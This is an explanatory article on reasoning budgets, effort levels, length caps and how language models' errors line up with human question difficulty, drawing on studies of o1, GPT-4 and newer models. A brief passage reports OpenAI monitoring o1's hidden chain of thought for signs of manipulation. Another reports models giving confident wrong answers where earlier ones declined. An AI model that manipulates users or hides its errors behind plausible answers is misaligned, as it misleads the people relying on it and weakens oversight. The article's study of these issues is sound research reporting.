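# Reasoning-token budgets and question difficulty in reasoning models such as OpenAI o1

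## What do "reasoning budget" and "question difficulty" mean?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Users and testers can ask for more or less of this working, and more of it usually brings a higher score at a higher cost. The score is the number of right answers, so it doesn't show which questions the model got right. People expect anyone who can solve a hard problem to solve an easy one of the same kind. Language models sometimes solve the hard one and fail the easy one, and researchers have begun to measure whether longer reasoning makes their errors fit that expectation better.

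### Tokens, chains of thought and o1

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output. If the model writes out the steps of a calculation first, it can use them to produce the answer. These written steps are called a chain of thought. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces the practice to the trick of prompting a model to think step by step, which came from a May 2022 paper.

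OpenAI released preview versions of o1 on 12 September 2024. o1 was trained to produce a long chain of thought, so users no longer had to ask for one. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) only outlines the method. The company applied reinforcement learning to the chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many outputs and an algorithm strengthens the ones that earn a reward. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to split tricky steps into simpler ones, correct mistakes and change approach when the current one was failing. The announcement plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a fifteen-question contest exam for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rises with the amount of reinforcement learning in one plot and with the computation o1 used while answering in the other. Both plots show computation on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies it by the same factor.

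Test-time compute is all the computation used to answer a question after training is over. It includes the reasoning tokens a model writes before its final answer, as well as any repeated attempts at the question. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000. A reasoning budget controls only how many reasoning tokens the model writes in each attempt.

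Users of o1 see a model-written summary of that chain instead of the chain itself. Developers using the API see a count of reasoning tokens, which they pay for at the ordinary output rate. OpenAI said it hid the text partly because it wanted to monitor the chain for signs of, for example, manipulation. That meant not training the chain on policy or user preferences, and OpenAI did not want to show users such unfiltered text. It also cited competitive advantage. Willison objected that developers would be running complex prompts without seeing key details of how those prompts were evaluated. Researchers can therefore measure how long o1 reasoned but cannot check what it wrote.

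### The budget and the tokens spent

A reasoning budget is a limit or target for reasoning tokens, set either as a number or as an effort level. In late 2026, levels are the norm. OpenAI's developer guide lists "none", "minimal", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max", though each model accepts only some of them (GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept "none"). Claude Fable 5.2 has five levels from "low" to "max", with "high" as the default, according to Anthropic's *Effort*, and a request with a numeric thinking budget returns an error, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Google's documentation for its Gemini 3 models replaces the numeric budgets of Gemini 2.5 with levels from "minimal" to "high". The newer Gemini 4 Carbon also takes a level with each request, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is in AI Gateway* (2026), a notice from ngrok, which sells access to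 the model.

None of these levels fixes how many tokens the model will write. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes its levels as relative guidelines. Google Cloud's *Thinking* calls even the older numeric budget a soft limit, and gives an example in which the model used 886 tokens to solve x² + 4x + 4 = 0 under a budget of 1,024. The number of tokens also varies from question to question at a single setting. OpenAI puts the range at a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

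The budget and the tokens spent need separate names because they can move in opposite directions. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 339 Korean exam questions. The model averaged 7,362 output tokens per question at medium effort and 6,210 at high effort, while its score rose from 96.2% to 98.5%. These two results would suggest that more reasoning helped if plotted against effort level, but that it hurt if plotted against tokens.

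Developers can also set a different kind of limit, a hard cap on the combined length of the reasoning and the answer. A model that reaches the cap stops, sometimes before it has written any answer. If a tester marks that blank as an error, the score reflects the cap as much as the question's difficulty.

### Three kinds of difficulty

"Hard" has at least three meanings in this field, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

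Human difficulty is how hard people find a question. Researchers measure it by the share of people who get the question wrong, by how long people take, or by asking people to rate it. An error rate from a large group is probably the most reliable of these measures, and the Korean data are unusual in having one. The questions come from the mathematics section of the College Scholastic Ability Test, Korea's national university entrance exam, between 2014 and 2025. After each exam, the online platform of Korea's educational broadcaster collects answers from a large share of the test-takers and publishes the error rate for many of the questions. This is a cohort error rate, meaning the share of a defined group of human test-takers who got a question wrong.

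The rate is limited because it describes only the people who took that exam, in the format they took it in. Of the 339 questions, 203 were originally multiple-choice with five options, so an examinee who knew nothing had a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly. Park and colleagues removed the options before giving the questions to models. They therefore use the rates to rank questions from easier to harder, and do not treat a rate of 40% as a target for models.

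Labelled difficulty is the level that a question's authors or examiners assign. The MATH dataset, a standard collection of competition problems, uses levels 1 to 5. The Korean exam uses points, and each of its 339 questions is worth 3 or 4. Labels can be assigned without human test-takers, but they track human difficulty only roughly. On 148 of the Korean questions, at most half of the examinees answered wrongly. Only 76 questions are worth 3 points, so at least 72 of these easier questions are worth 4. Labels also predict model accuracy less well than the examinees' error rate does. When models answered without reasoning, the error rate accounted for 27% of the variation in average model accuracy across questions, and points accounted for 15%. With reasoning, the figures were 18% and 5%.

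Apparent difficulty is how often a given model fails a question at a given budget, so it changes when the model or the budget does. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compares models with people on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B averaged 50.96% at medium effort and 25.02% at low effort on the same puzzles. Their apparent difficulty for the model was therefore higher at low effort, while their difficulty for people was unchanged.

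The main problem with using model failures to measure difficulty is that we then can't test whether models and people fail on the same questions. Failures are easy to collect, though, and Park and colleagues tested a version of this measure. They found that the amount of disagreement among models on a question predicted average model accuracy better than the human error rate did, but this prediction is partly circular because disagreement and accuracy are calculated from the same answers.

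Question 24 of the 2019 exam's Type-Ga paper shows how much the three kinds of difficulty can differ. The correct answer is 4, and 37.7% of examinees missed it, so it was fairly easy for humans. Its label must be 3 or 4 points, but neither value would show whether the question is easy, because 4-point questions appear throughout the easy group. Its apparent difficulty for GPT-OSS-120B depended heavily on the reasoning budget. When instructed to give only the answer, the model got it right using 576 output tokens. With reasoning on, it wrote derivations of 3,000 to 4,000 tokens and was wrong in all five trials, answering 4√13 or 16.

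### Equal scores, opposite errors

Park and colleagues illustrate why this matters with two models that each solve seven questions out of ten. The example below uses a similar pair, with invented error rates.

| Question | People who miss it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | right | wrong |
| 2 | 15% | right | wrong |
| 3 | 25% | right | wrong |
| 4 | 35% | right | right |
| 5 | 45% | right | right |
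| 6 | 55% | right | right |
| 7 | 65% | right | right |
| 8 | 75% | wrong | right |
| 9 | 85% | wrong | right |
| 10 | 95% | wrong | right |

Both models score 70%, so the scores alone don't distinguish them. A teacher would recognize Model A's answers as those of a capable student who reached the limit of their ability near the end. Model B's answers would look very odd, and they would also make it hard to know when to trust the model, because someone who watched it solve question 10 would naturally assume it could also solve question 1.

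Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a model's errors become more frequent as human difficulty rises. One simple way to measure it is to count each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0, then correlate these values with the human error rates. The questions Model A missed have an average human error rate of 85%, compared with 35% for those it solved, and the correlation is +0.80. For Model B, the averages are 15% and 65%, and the correlation is −0.80. A model with random errors would have a correlation near zero. A failure of concordance, like Model B's, is called a score-difficulty mismatch.

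Real models show varying degrees of concordance with people on which problems are hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) covers 160 problems about inferring the most likely explanation. People scored 82.5% on the problems that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8%, which is below chance, on those it got wrong. The correlation was 0.53.

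Concordance is also separate from ability. *The Shared Word* (2026) groups 200 Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Phi-4 Reasoning, a small model, did poorly in every group, but its accuracy rose steadily from 2.7% on the puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong to 15.2% on those that all three got right. Mistral 7B did about as poorly, but without a steady rise. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, at max effort, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong. That isn't in itself a mismatch, because a model may simply be better than people at a task. A mismatch appears only if the model also misses questions that people find easy.

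High concordance also does not prove that a model reasons as people do. Park and colleagues note that their measure is based only on answers, and a model may reach the answer to a hard question by a route that no examinee would take. Concordance describes where the errors fall, which is useful for guessing where the next one will be.

A larger budget can remove most of the errors whose pattern one wants to study, which makes it harder to compare budgets this way. On the Korean questions, GPT-5.1 scored 8.8% with reasoning off and 93.2% at high effort, or roughly 309 errors versus 23. A pattern is much more likely to appear by chance among 23 errors than among 309.

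Finally, suppose a third model answers the same ten questions on a small budget and misses numbers 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10. It scores 50%, and its errors have a correlation of −0.17 with human difficulty. On a larger budget it scores 70%. If it now gets questions 1 and 2 right, the correlation rises to +0.42, and its remaining errors are closer to what people would expect. If it instead gets questions 9 and 10 right, it makes the same errors as Model B, and the correlation falls to −0.80. The score rises by 20 points in both cases, so we also need to ask whether a larger budget improves the pattern of errors.

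## Why do language models miss easy questions while solving hard ones?

Language models were missing easy questions while solving harder ones well before o1. According to a press release from Universitat Politècnica de València, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in 2022 that "maybe over time that discrepancy will diminish". Longer reasoning was a plausible way to reduce it, because many errors on easy questions look like slips, and a model that writes out its steps has a chance to catch a slip before it answers. Researchers have since found several causes for these errors, but none explains every case.

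### A test of 32 models

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Ten were from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open family from the BigScience project. Some were "raw" models, which had only learned to continue text. Others had extra training to follow instructions, in many cases with human feedback. None was a reasoning model, and most had little room to write out any working. For example, the limit for an anagram was 72 tokens, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could use 1,000.

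The questions covered five domains:

| Domain | Questions | What made a question harder | Example, with the failure rate people expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | More carrying | 24427 + 7120 (35%) |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | More letters | "efe" (18%) |
| Locality | 2,341 | Less well-known cities | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto (92%) |
| Science | 1,544 | Human judgements of difficulty | What light shining through a diamond can do (37%) |
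| Transforms | 730 | Longer texts and more changes | Extract the domain from an email address (39%) |

The percentages come from a survey in which Zhou and colleagues asked people how hard the questions seemed. They then picked the feature of each domain that best matched the replies and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 35 means that people expect an average person to fail 35% of the time. This is a weaker measure of human difficulty than the error rate of a group of people who answered the questions, because it records only expectations, but users rely on expectations when deciding whether to give a model a task.

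Most participants were not experts, so the scores are high in some domains. All three published sample questions on locality score above 90, so the easy end of that domain may contain questions that few people would call easy.

The researchers gave each model every question in 15 phrasings. They classified about 4.2 million answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant (refusals, evasions and text that doesn't answer the question). They then examined difficulty concordance, how often models avoided questions, and how stable the results were across phrasings.

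### Errors at the easy end

In all the models, accuracy fell as questions got harder for humans, and the correlation was high everywhere except in BLOOM's additions. People's expectations therefore helped predict where a model would fail, but relying on them was unsafe because the models also failed on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Only GPT-4's science answers were almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

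Zhou and colleagues conclude that users had no safe operating zone, meaning a range of difficulty where a wrong answer is unlikely. Such a zone could exist among easy questions if the model got them all right, or among hard questions if it declined them all. A perfect record is a demanding standard, and people make mistakes on easy sums too. The finding is much more damning for a model that misses 40% of the easiest questions than for one that misses 1%.

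They also report that the instruction-trained models had lower difficulty concordance than the raw ones. Unlike the correlation used in the previous section, their measure gives the top score to a model that solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. Suppose, for illustration, that an old model solves 70% of the easiest questions and 10% of the hardest, while its successor solves 80% and 60%. The successor is better at both ends, but its concordance would normally be lower because its accuracy drops by only 20 points instead of 60. Some of the reported decline could therefore reflect progress on hard questions, although the errors on easy questions are a problem however one measures concordance.

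Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers' aims are the cause. Larger training sets tend to include more difficult examples, which may crowd out simple ones, and answering one more hard question correctly raises a benchmark score as much as answering one more easy one.

### Wrong answers in place of refusals

Users could tolerate a model with uneven accuracy if it declined the questions it was going to get wrong. The early GPT-3 models often failed to give a usable answer, but the failure was obvious. By GPT-4, these non-answers had almost vanished, replaced partly by correct answers and partly by plausible wrong ones. The models also didn't avoid hard questions much more than easy ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that developers had trained models not to hedge.

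In a second survey, participants saw a model's output and marked it as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they recognised as hard. According to Futurism, they misjudged between 10% and 40% of answers. Relying on people to catch errors was close to safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, because anyone can check those quickly.

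Newer models decline questions more sensibly, at least in some tests. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) reports that models rarely abstained on easier multiple-choice tests and abstained more on SuperGPQA, a harder one. But six of the eight models that abstained least on SuperGPQA were GPT models.

Wording can also affect whether a model answers correctly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds at "3913 + 92 =". Instruction training made results more stable across the 15 phrasings, but some instability remained at every level of difficulty. Some phrasings did well on hard questions and worse on easy ones, so a user who chose a wording because it worked on a few hard questions could end up with more errors on easy ones.

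Some evidence suggests that reasoning makes models less sensitive to how a question is worded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares six sizes of the Qwen 3 model with long reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised both accuracy and consistency across paraphrases, but considerable instability remained. *FormInv* (2026) tests nine models on paraphrased mathematical statements. On hard theorems, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were the least sensitive to wording, with scores of 17.3% and 17.6% against 19.9% for the next best. They had no advantage on theorems of medium difficulty. If that pattern holds elsewhere, reasoning stabilises answers to hard questions more than answers to the easier ones that models unexpectedly miss.

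### o1 and the word "yummy"

Zhou and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main study and warned that such models might behave differently. They then published a supplement with examples from four newer models, including o1-preview and o1-mini. Part of it pairs a hard question that a model solved with a much simpler one from the same domain that it missed. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but it answered "mummy" for "myyum". The right answer is "yummy", since "mummy" needs a third m. LLaMA 3.1 405B, which is not a reasoning model, also missed an anagram of "yummy".

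The document also shows that o1-mini spent 103 seconds on one question and o1-preview spent more than 102 seconds on another, and both got them wrong. These questions came from the hardest 1% of their domains, so a person would expect a model to fail them. The complaint is that the models spent so long and still gave an answer instead of declining.

These are all selected anecdotes, as the authors say. They chose the pairs because the model had missed the easy question, and anyone who looked long enough could find such a pair even for a model that solved 99% of five-letter anagrams. The examples show that o1-preview could make this kind of error, but not how often it did, whether it did so less often than GPT-4, or whether a different reasoning budget would have changed the answer. The university's press release says that difficulty mismatch remains a problem for o1, which is a stronger claim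 than these examples can support. To estimate a rate, researchers have to fix the questions in advance and count every answer, as Park and colleagues did with the Korean exam.

### When the hard question contains the easy one

One objection to the anagram example is that "hard" and "easy" are matters of judgement. A long anagram has more letters to rearrange, but its letters may also be more distinctive. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, avoided this problem by building the hard question out of the easy one. An easy question might give John two houses with three bedrooms each and ask for the number of bedrooms. The hard version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows, so solving it includes the work of solving the easy one.

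The researchers took 732 easy questions from existing tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following. GPT-4 drafted harder versions, and human annotators selected and corrected them. The consistency score is the probability that a model answers the easy question correctly, given that it has answered the hard one correctly:

consistency = Σ P(easy) × P(hard) / Σ P(hard)

Each sum runs over all the pairs, and each P is the model's chance of getting that question right in a single attempt. In a hypothetical example with two pairs, a model has a 100% chance on the easy question and 80% on the hard one in the first pair, and 50% and 20% in the second. Its consistency is (0.8 + 0.1) / 1.0, or 90%. If we swap the chances for the two easy questions, the model's average accuracy on easy questions and on hard questions stays the same, but its consistency falls to 60%.

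GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score, 92.2%, which means that when it solved the hard question, it missed the easy one about 8% of the time. Its scores were 96.8% in mathematics, 91.8% in instruction following and 88.1% in code. Yang and colleagues say that people would in theory score 100% if they weren't careless, but they didn't test any people.

A consistency score of 92.2% should be judged against the model's ordinary accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo solved 85.5% of all the easy coding questions and 88.1% of those whose harder version it had solved, so success on the harder version made success on the easier one only slightly more likely. Llama 2 70B, a much weaker model, solved 34.5% of the easy coding questions, but its consistency score was 74.7%, so success on the harder version made success on the easier one much more likely.

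Yang and colleagues measure this with a relative score, which shows where a model's consistency falls between the lowest and highest they would expect at its level of ability. On coding questions, GPT-4 Turbo scored 34.8% and Llama 2 70B scored 81.5%. GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger model, made fewer errors, but its errors followed difficulty less closely. Zhou and colleagues found something similar using another method.

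The mathematical errors that Yang and colleagues examined in GPT-4 were mostly mundane. In one case, the easy question contained an unnecessary detail, and the model reached the right answer but then added a step that made it wrong. In others, it used Thursday's figure instead of Tuesday's, read "cost of travel" as the cost of the tickets, started counting from day 1 instead of day 0, or made an arithmetic error. Yang and colleagues say the deeper reasons for the inconsistency remain unclear, but training may be one of them. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on different mixtures of easy and hard problems, consistency generally rose with the share of hard ones, but a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy did better than hard problems alone.

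### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

No one seems to have rerun these pairs directly on reasoning models. The closest test is in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which took 97 well-known puzzles and edited each one slightly to make the answer obvious. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The puzzle is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, but proving it takes some mathematics. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, leaving every chameleon maroon.

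| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 77.3% | 48.5% | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 |

The reasoning models did better than GPT-4o on the trivial versions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning turned off had nearly the same gap as o1. These models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and Malek and colleagues did not vary the reasoning budget of any of them, so the results don't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

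One apparent cause is memorisation. The original puzzles are all over the internet, and models often reproduced the familiar solution when the trivial version no longer called for it. In 22 of its 97 solutions to the trivial versions, o1 gave a wrong answer with an argument almost identical to the original puzzle's solution. To test this explanation, the researchers rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles with a new setting, for example turning chameleons into football fans. Every model improved, with o1 rising from 50% to 59% and o3 from 75% to 80%. o3 scored 73% on the 64 original puzzles, so it did no worse on the trivial versions of this subset even before they were rewritten. o1 still missed about four in ten of the rewritten puzzles, and memorised text can't easily account for all of those errors.

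Malek and colleagues also tested tasks that are tedious for people but not conceptually hard, such as counting words in a long paragraph or evaluating a long logical formula. With formulas of up to 4 nested levels, o1 picked the right one of four options at least 98% of the time. With 12 levels, it did so 35% to 43% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Small error rates compound over many steps, so a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. A person may call such a task easy because each step is easy, but a model's chance of success depends heavily on the number of steps.

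### Is the difficulty visible inside the model?

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) gives strong evidence that models have information about which questions people find hard, so a lack of this information is unlikely to explain the mismatch. Lugoloobi and Russell recorded the internal activations of 60 models at the end of a question, before the model had written anything, and trained a linear formula to predict difficulty from them. For American contest mathematics, with difficulty based on human results, the best predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the true values. For grade-school problems, with difficulty based on other models' results, the best correlation was 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell infer that models represent human difficulty better than model difficulty, but the two figures come from different sets of questions, which may explain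 part of the gap.

A model may not make good use of information that researchers can extract from it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) asked models to rate the difficulty of graduate economics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. The models recognised the very hardest problems, but below that level their ratings barely tracked whether they could solve the problems. A misleading hint also did the most damage on problems that the model had rated as easy. Users therefore can't rely on a model's ratings alone to tell which questions it will answer correctly.

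### Should a model fail as people do?

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) argues that the mismatch matters because people choose what to ask a model based on what they have seen it do. A model that solves everything another model solves, and more, can never score lower on a fixed test, but this guarantee doesn't hold when people choose the questions.

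Their example has two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic, and it makes no errors. The same user sees the second model handle multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do any mathematics, and gives it all three subjects. If the questions are split equally among the subjects, the second model gets a third of them wrong, even though it is more capable.

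To study how people generalise from a model's answers, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the estimate did not change, but a trained model could predict the changes that did occur. The researchers used those predictions to estimate how well various models would do on the questions people would trust them with. Larger models did better when mistakes had minor consequences, but the largest could do worse when the consequences were serious, because a few good answers made people overconfident. These results describe first impressions of models from the GPT-4 generation, and someone who uses one model every day might learn its weak spots.

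The opposing view is that a tool need not fail as people do. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) assumes that difficulty depends on who is facing the task, and that models have their own strengths and weaknesses. In *On the Perception of Difficulty*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) criticize earlier research for estimating difficulty separately for people and AI, and call for comparing the two under the same conditions. On this view, users should learn a model's strengths and weaknesses instead of wishing they matched a person's. A model that failed wherever people fail would also be least useful on the questions where they most need help, and a human reviewer would struggle to catch its mistakes.

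This argument works less well for a language model than for a calculator, whose limits anyone can learn once, because a model's limits are hard to find. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the errors as local and opaque, meaning that a model may answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one. The value of such a tool depends partly on whether users can find out where it is reliable. Yang and colleagues add that different models were inconsistent on entirely different questions, so what a user learns about one model may not apply to the next.

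The disagreement is mostly about whether the user has another way to find errors. A programmer who tests every function has little reason to care whether the failures look human. Someone who asks for a fact or a calculation and can't easily check the answer has to decide whether to trust it by how hard the question looks, and will probably check the easy ones least. That person needs a model with a very low error rate on easy questions, which a model can have without failing more of the hard ones.

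## How does longer reasoning help, and how is its length set?

Writing out its reasoning can help a model avoid or catch the slips that cause many errors on easy questions. But raising the token budget doesn't always make a model reason longer, and lowering it can stop the model before it reaches an answer.

### Why written working helps

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the results of the one below, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can carry out before it produces a token. The new token then joins the input for another pass through the stack, so each reasoning token adds a round of computation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that Brown-Cohen and colleagues bounded how much step-by-step computation a transformer can do without writing it down.

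A model can also store intermediate results by writing them down. To multiply 48 by 37, for example, it can write 48 × 30 = 1,440, then 48 × 7 = 336, and add the two to get 1,776. Each line is easier than the original question, and the model can read the first product from the text instead of working it out again. Prompting a model to think out loud thus makes it more capable and also moves more of the relevant computation into language, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out.

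Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, describe the effect in terms of probability:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(working | question) × P(answer | question, working)

The sum runs over every chain of reasoning the model might write. A model that answers a complex question immediately spreads its probability over many candidate answers, and each useful reasoning step concentrates that probability on fewer of them. Under the formula, reasoning can also do harm, because a plausible but mistaken derivation makes a wrong answer more likely.

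A model can use its working to check a step, go back or try another method. In one case that Zeng and colleagues examined, the model wrote "Wait" near the beginning and found a misinterpretation. More than a thousand tokens later it wrote "Wait" again, rechecked a step it had already confirmed, and used another 700 tokens. Automatically removing the wasteful checks while keeping the useful ones is hard. The researchers tried training models on reasoning with low-confidence text filtered out. The filter deleted more than 90% of phrases such as "Wait" and "Actually", which they list among the reasons the training failed.

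Backtracking often fails to correct reasoning that has gone wrong. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, took unfinished reasoning from Qwen, an open model family from Alibaba, at points where it led to a wrong answer. The model recovered in 20% to 30% of cases when asked for a written answer immediately, and in 26.5% to 38.2% when allowed to reason at length first. Even with the longer reasoning, it often kept the same wrong answer.

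The same researchers tested whether the content of the reasoning matters or only its length. When they replaced a model's reasoning with equally long reasoning from a different question, accuracy fell by 18.1 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 17.8 points for Qwen3-14B. Shuffled or random tokens reduced accuracy less, perhaps because gibberish doesn't lead the model towards a wrong answer.

A model's written steps don't have to be valid for its answer to be right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports that right answers on grade-school mathematics often come with invalid written steps, and more often on harder problems. Either those errors don't affect the answer, or the model does some of the reasoning without writing it down.

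### How small slips add up

Invented figures can illustrate how checking helps. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and a single error ruins the answer, it solves an n-step question with probability 0.98ⁿ. If checking catches and fixes half of the errors, the probability rises to 0.99ⁿ.

| | 2-step question | 20-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Without checking | 96% | 67% |
| With checking | 98% | 82% |

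Checking adds 2 points on the short question and 15 on the long one, but it removes a similar share of the errors on both, half on the short question and 45% on the long one. A user who relies on the model for easy tasks would therefore see half as many mistakes, even though the small gain in points makes checking look unimportant for short questions.

The calculation assumes that slips are independent and that checking catches them equally often at every step. But a model that misreads a question may well misread it again when it checks, and checking can't supply a fact the model lacks. The number of steps in a question also isn't the same as how hard people find it.

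### Ways to set the length

Testers can impose a length, ask the model for one, or leave the choice to the model.

| Method | What the tester does | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | Stops the model at a fixed number of tokens | Whether the model finishes |
| Forced continuation | Prevents the model from ending its reasoning | How long it continues after it would have answered |
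| Number in the prompt | Asks for, say, at most 512 tokens | Typical length, but with little regard to the number |
| Effort level | Picks a level that the developer has trained into the model | How soon the model stops |
| Model's own choice | Nothing | Length varies with the question |

The best-known example of forced continuation is *s1* (2025), by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues. When their model was about to end its reasoning, the software suppressed the end marker and added "Wait" to make it continue. The extra tokens all come after the point where the model would have answered, so the method tests the value of reconsidering an answer. Reconsidering can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

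### What a hard cut-off does

A cut-off gives the tester the most control over length, but it can make a capable model score close to zero. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on 1,319 grade-school problems with its reasoning mode off, changing only the maximum answer length. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. The 256-token limit cut off 59.2% of the answers. In a separate run with reasoning mode on and the same 256-token limit, the model spent all its tokens on reasoning, never began an answer, and scored 8.4%.

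*Think More or Read More?* (2026) gives a formula for accuracy under a cap of g tokens:

accuracy(g) = p_max × φ(g)

Here p_max is the model's accuracy with unlimited tokens. The function φ(g) rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve and can be interpreted as the probability that a solution fits within g tokens. For example, if a model would eventually solve 90% of the questions and half of its solutions fit within 300 tokens, it scores 45% at a cap of 300. On this interpretation, raising the cap lets more solutions finish but doesn't make any of them better.

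Zeng and colleagues ran six models on four mathematics tests with progressively tighter length caps, and marked an answer wrong if it went over the cap. The table gives the average percentage scores.

| Model | 32K tokens | 16K | 8K | 4K | 1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.4 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 58.6 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-Next | 88.0 | 77.3 | 60.2 | 42.8 | 7.6 |
| GLM Air | 86.1 | 71.7 | 49.6 | 28.3 | 2.4 |
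| Hunyuan 3 | 81.5 | 70.7 | 60.6 | 46.3 | 22.4 |
| Step Flash | 80.2 | 71.7 | 63.2 | 53.4 | 25.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 80.0 | 55.9 | 38.5 | 21.0 | 0.1 |

The models' ranking changes with the cap. Gemini 3 Flash falls from first place to fourth, and Step Flash rises from fifth to first. When the cap was halved from 32K to 16K, Gemini 3 Flash, which had averaged 4,844 tokens per question, lost only 1 point, while Qwen 3.6 Plus, which had averaged 15,207, lost 24. The tighter the cap, the more the score depends on how concisely a model writes. Scores also fall first on the harder tests. At 4K, no model scored above 20% on AIME, the contest exam that OpenAI used for o1, while scores on the easier MATH questions ranged from 43% to 82%.

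One of the failures shows that a cap can stop a model just before it finishes its answer. The correct answer to an AIME problem was 117. Qwen3-8B found a workable method within a few hundred tokens, but rechecked it repeatedly and reached the 8,192-token limit just after writing "answer is 11". The scoring software found no usable answer and recorded an error.

o1 itself did badly in another of these comparisons, which apparently used a cap of 2,048 tokens. It scored 0% on the 2025 AIME and used an average of 1,976 tokens per question, although OpenAI had reported 74% on the 2024 exam. On the same 30 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80% at low effort and 43% at max effort, most likely because it ran out of room more often when it tried to reason for longer. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that o1 can't do contest mathematics and that extra effort makes a newer model worse.

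Reserving space for the answer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested this by stopping a model's reasoning after 256 tokens and giving it another 256 for the answer. The model scored 56.0%, compared with 87.0% with reasoning mode off and only 256 tokens in total. It also scored 56.0% when the reasoning and the answer shared 512 tokens, so lack of space for the answer was not the main cause of the low score.

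Carlon and colleagues found interrupted reasoning more helpful than *The Coupling Tax* did. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% without reasoning, 60.0% when they stopped its reasoning at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192. The different baselines probably explain much of the disagreement. Without reasoning, their model had to pick an option immediately, whereas the model in *The Coupling Tax* could still fit some working into its 256-token answer. Interrupted reasoning may therefore be better than an immediate answer but worse than a short, complete solution.

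### Asking for a number of tokens

A tester can instead state a limit in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. Verma asked Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning on grade-school problems to 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens, and it used an average of 433, 667 and 735 tokens respectively. It exceeded the two lower limits but stayed well under the highest, so quadrupling the limit increased the average length of its reasoning by only 70%.

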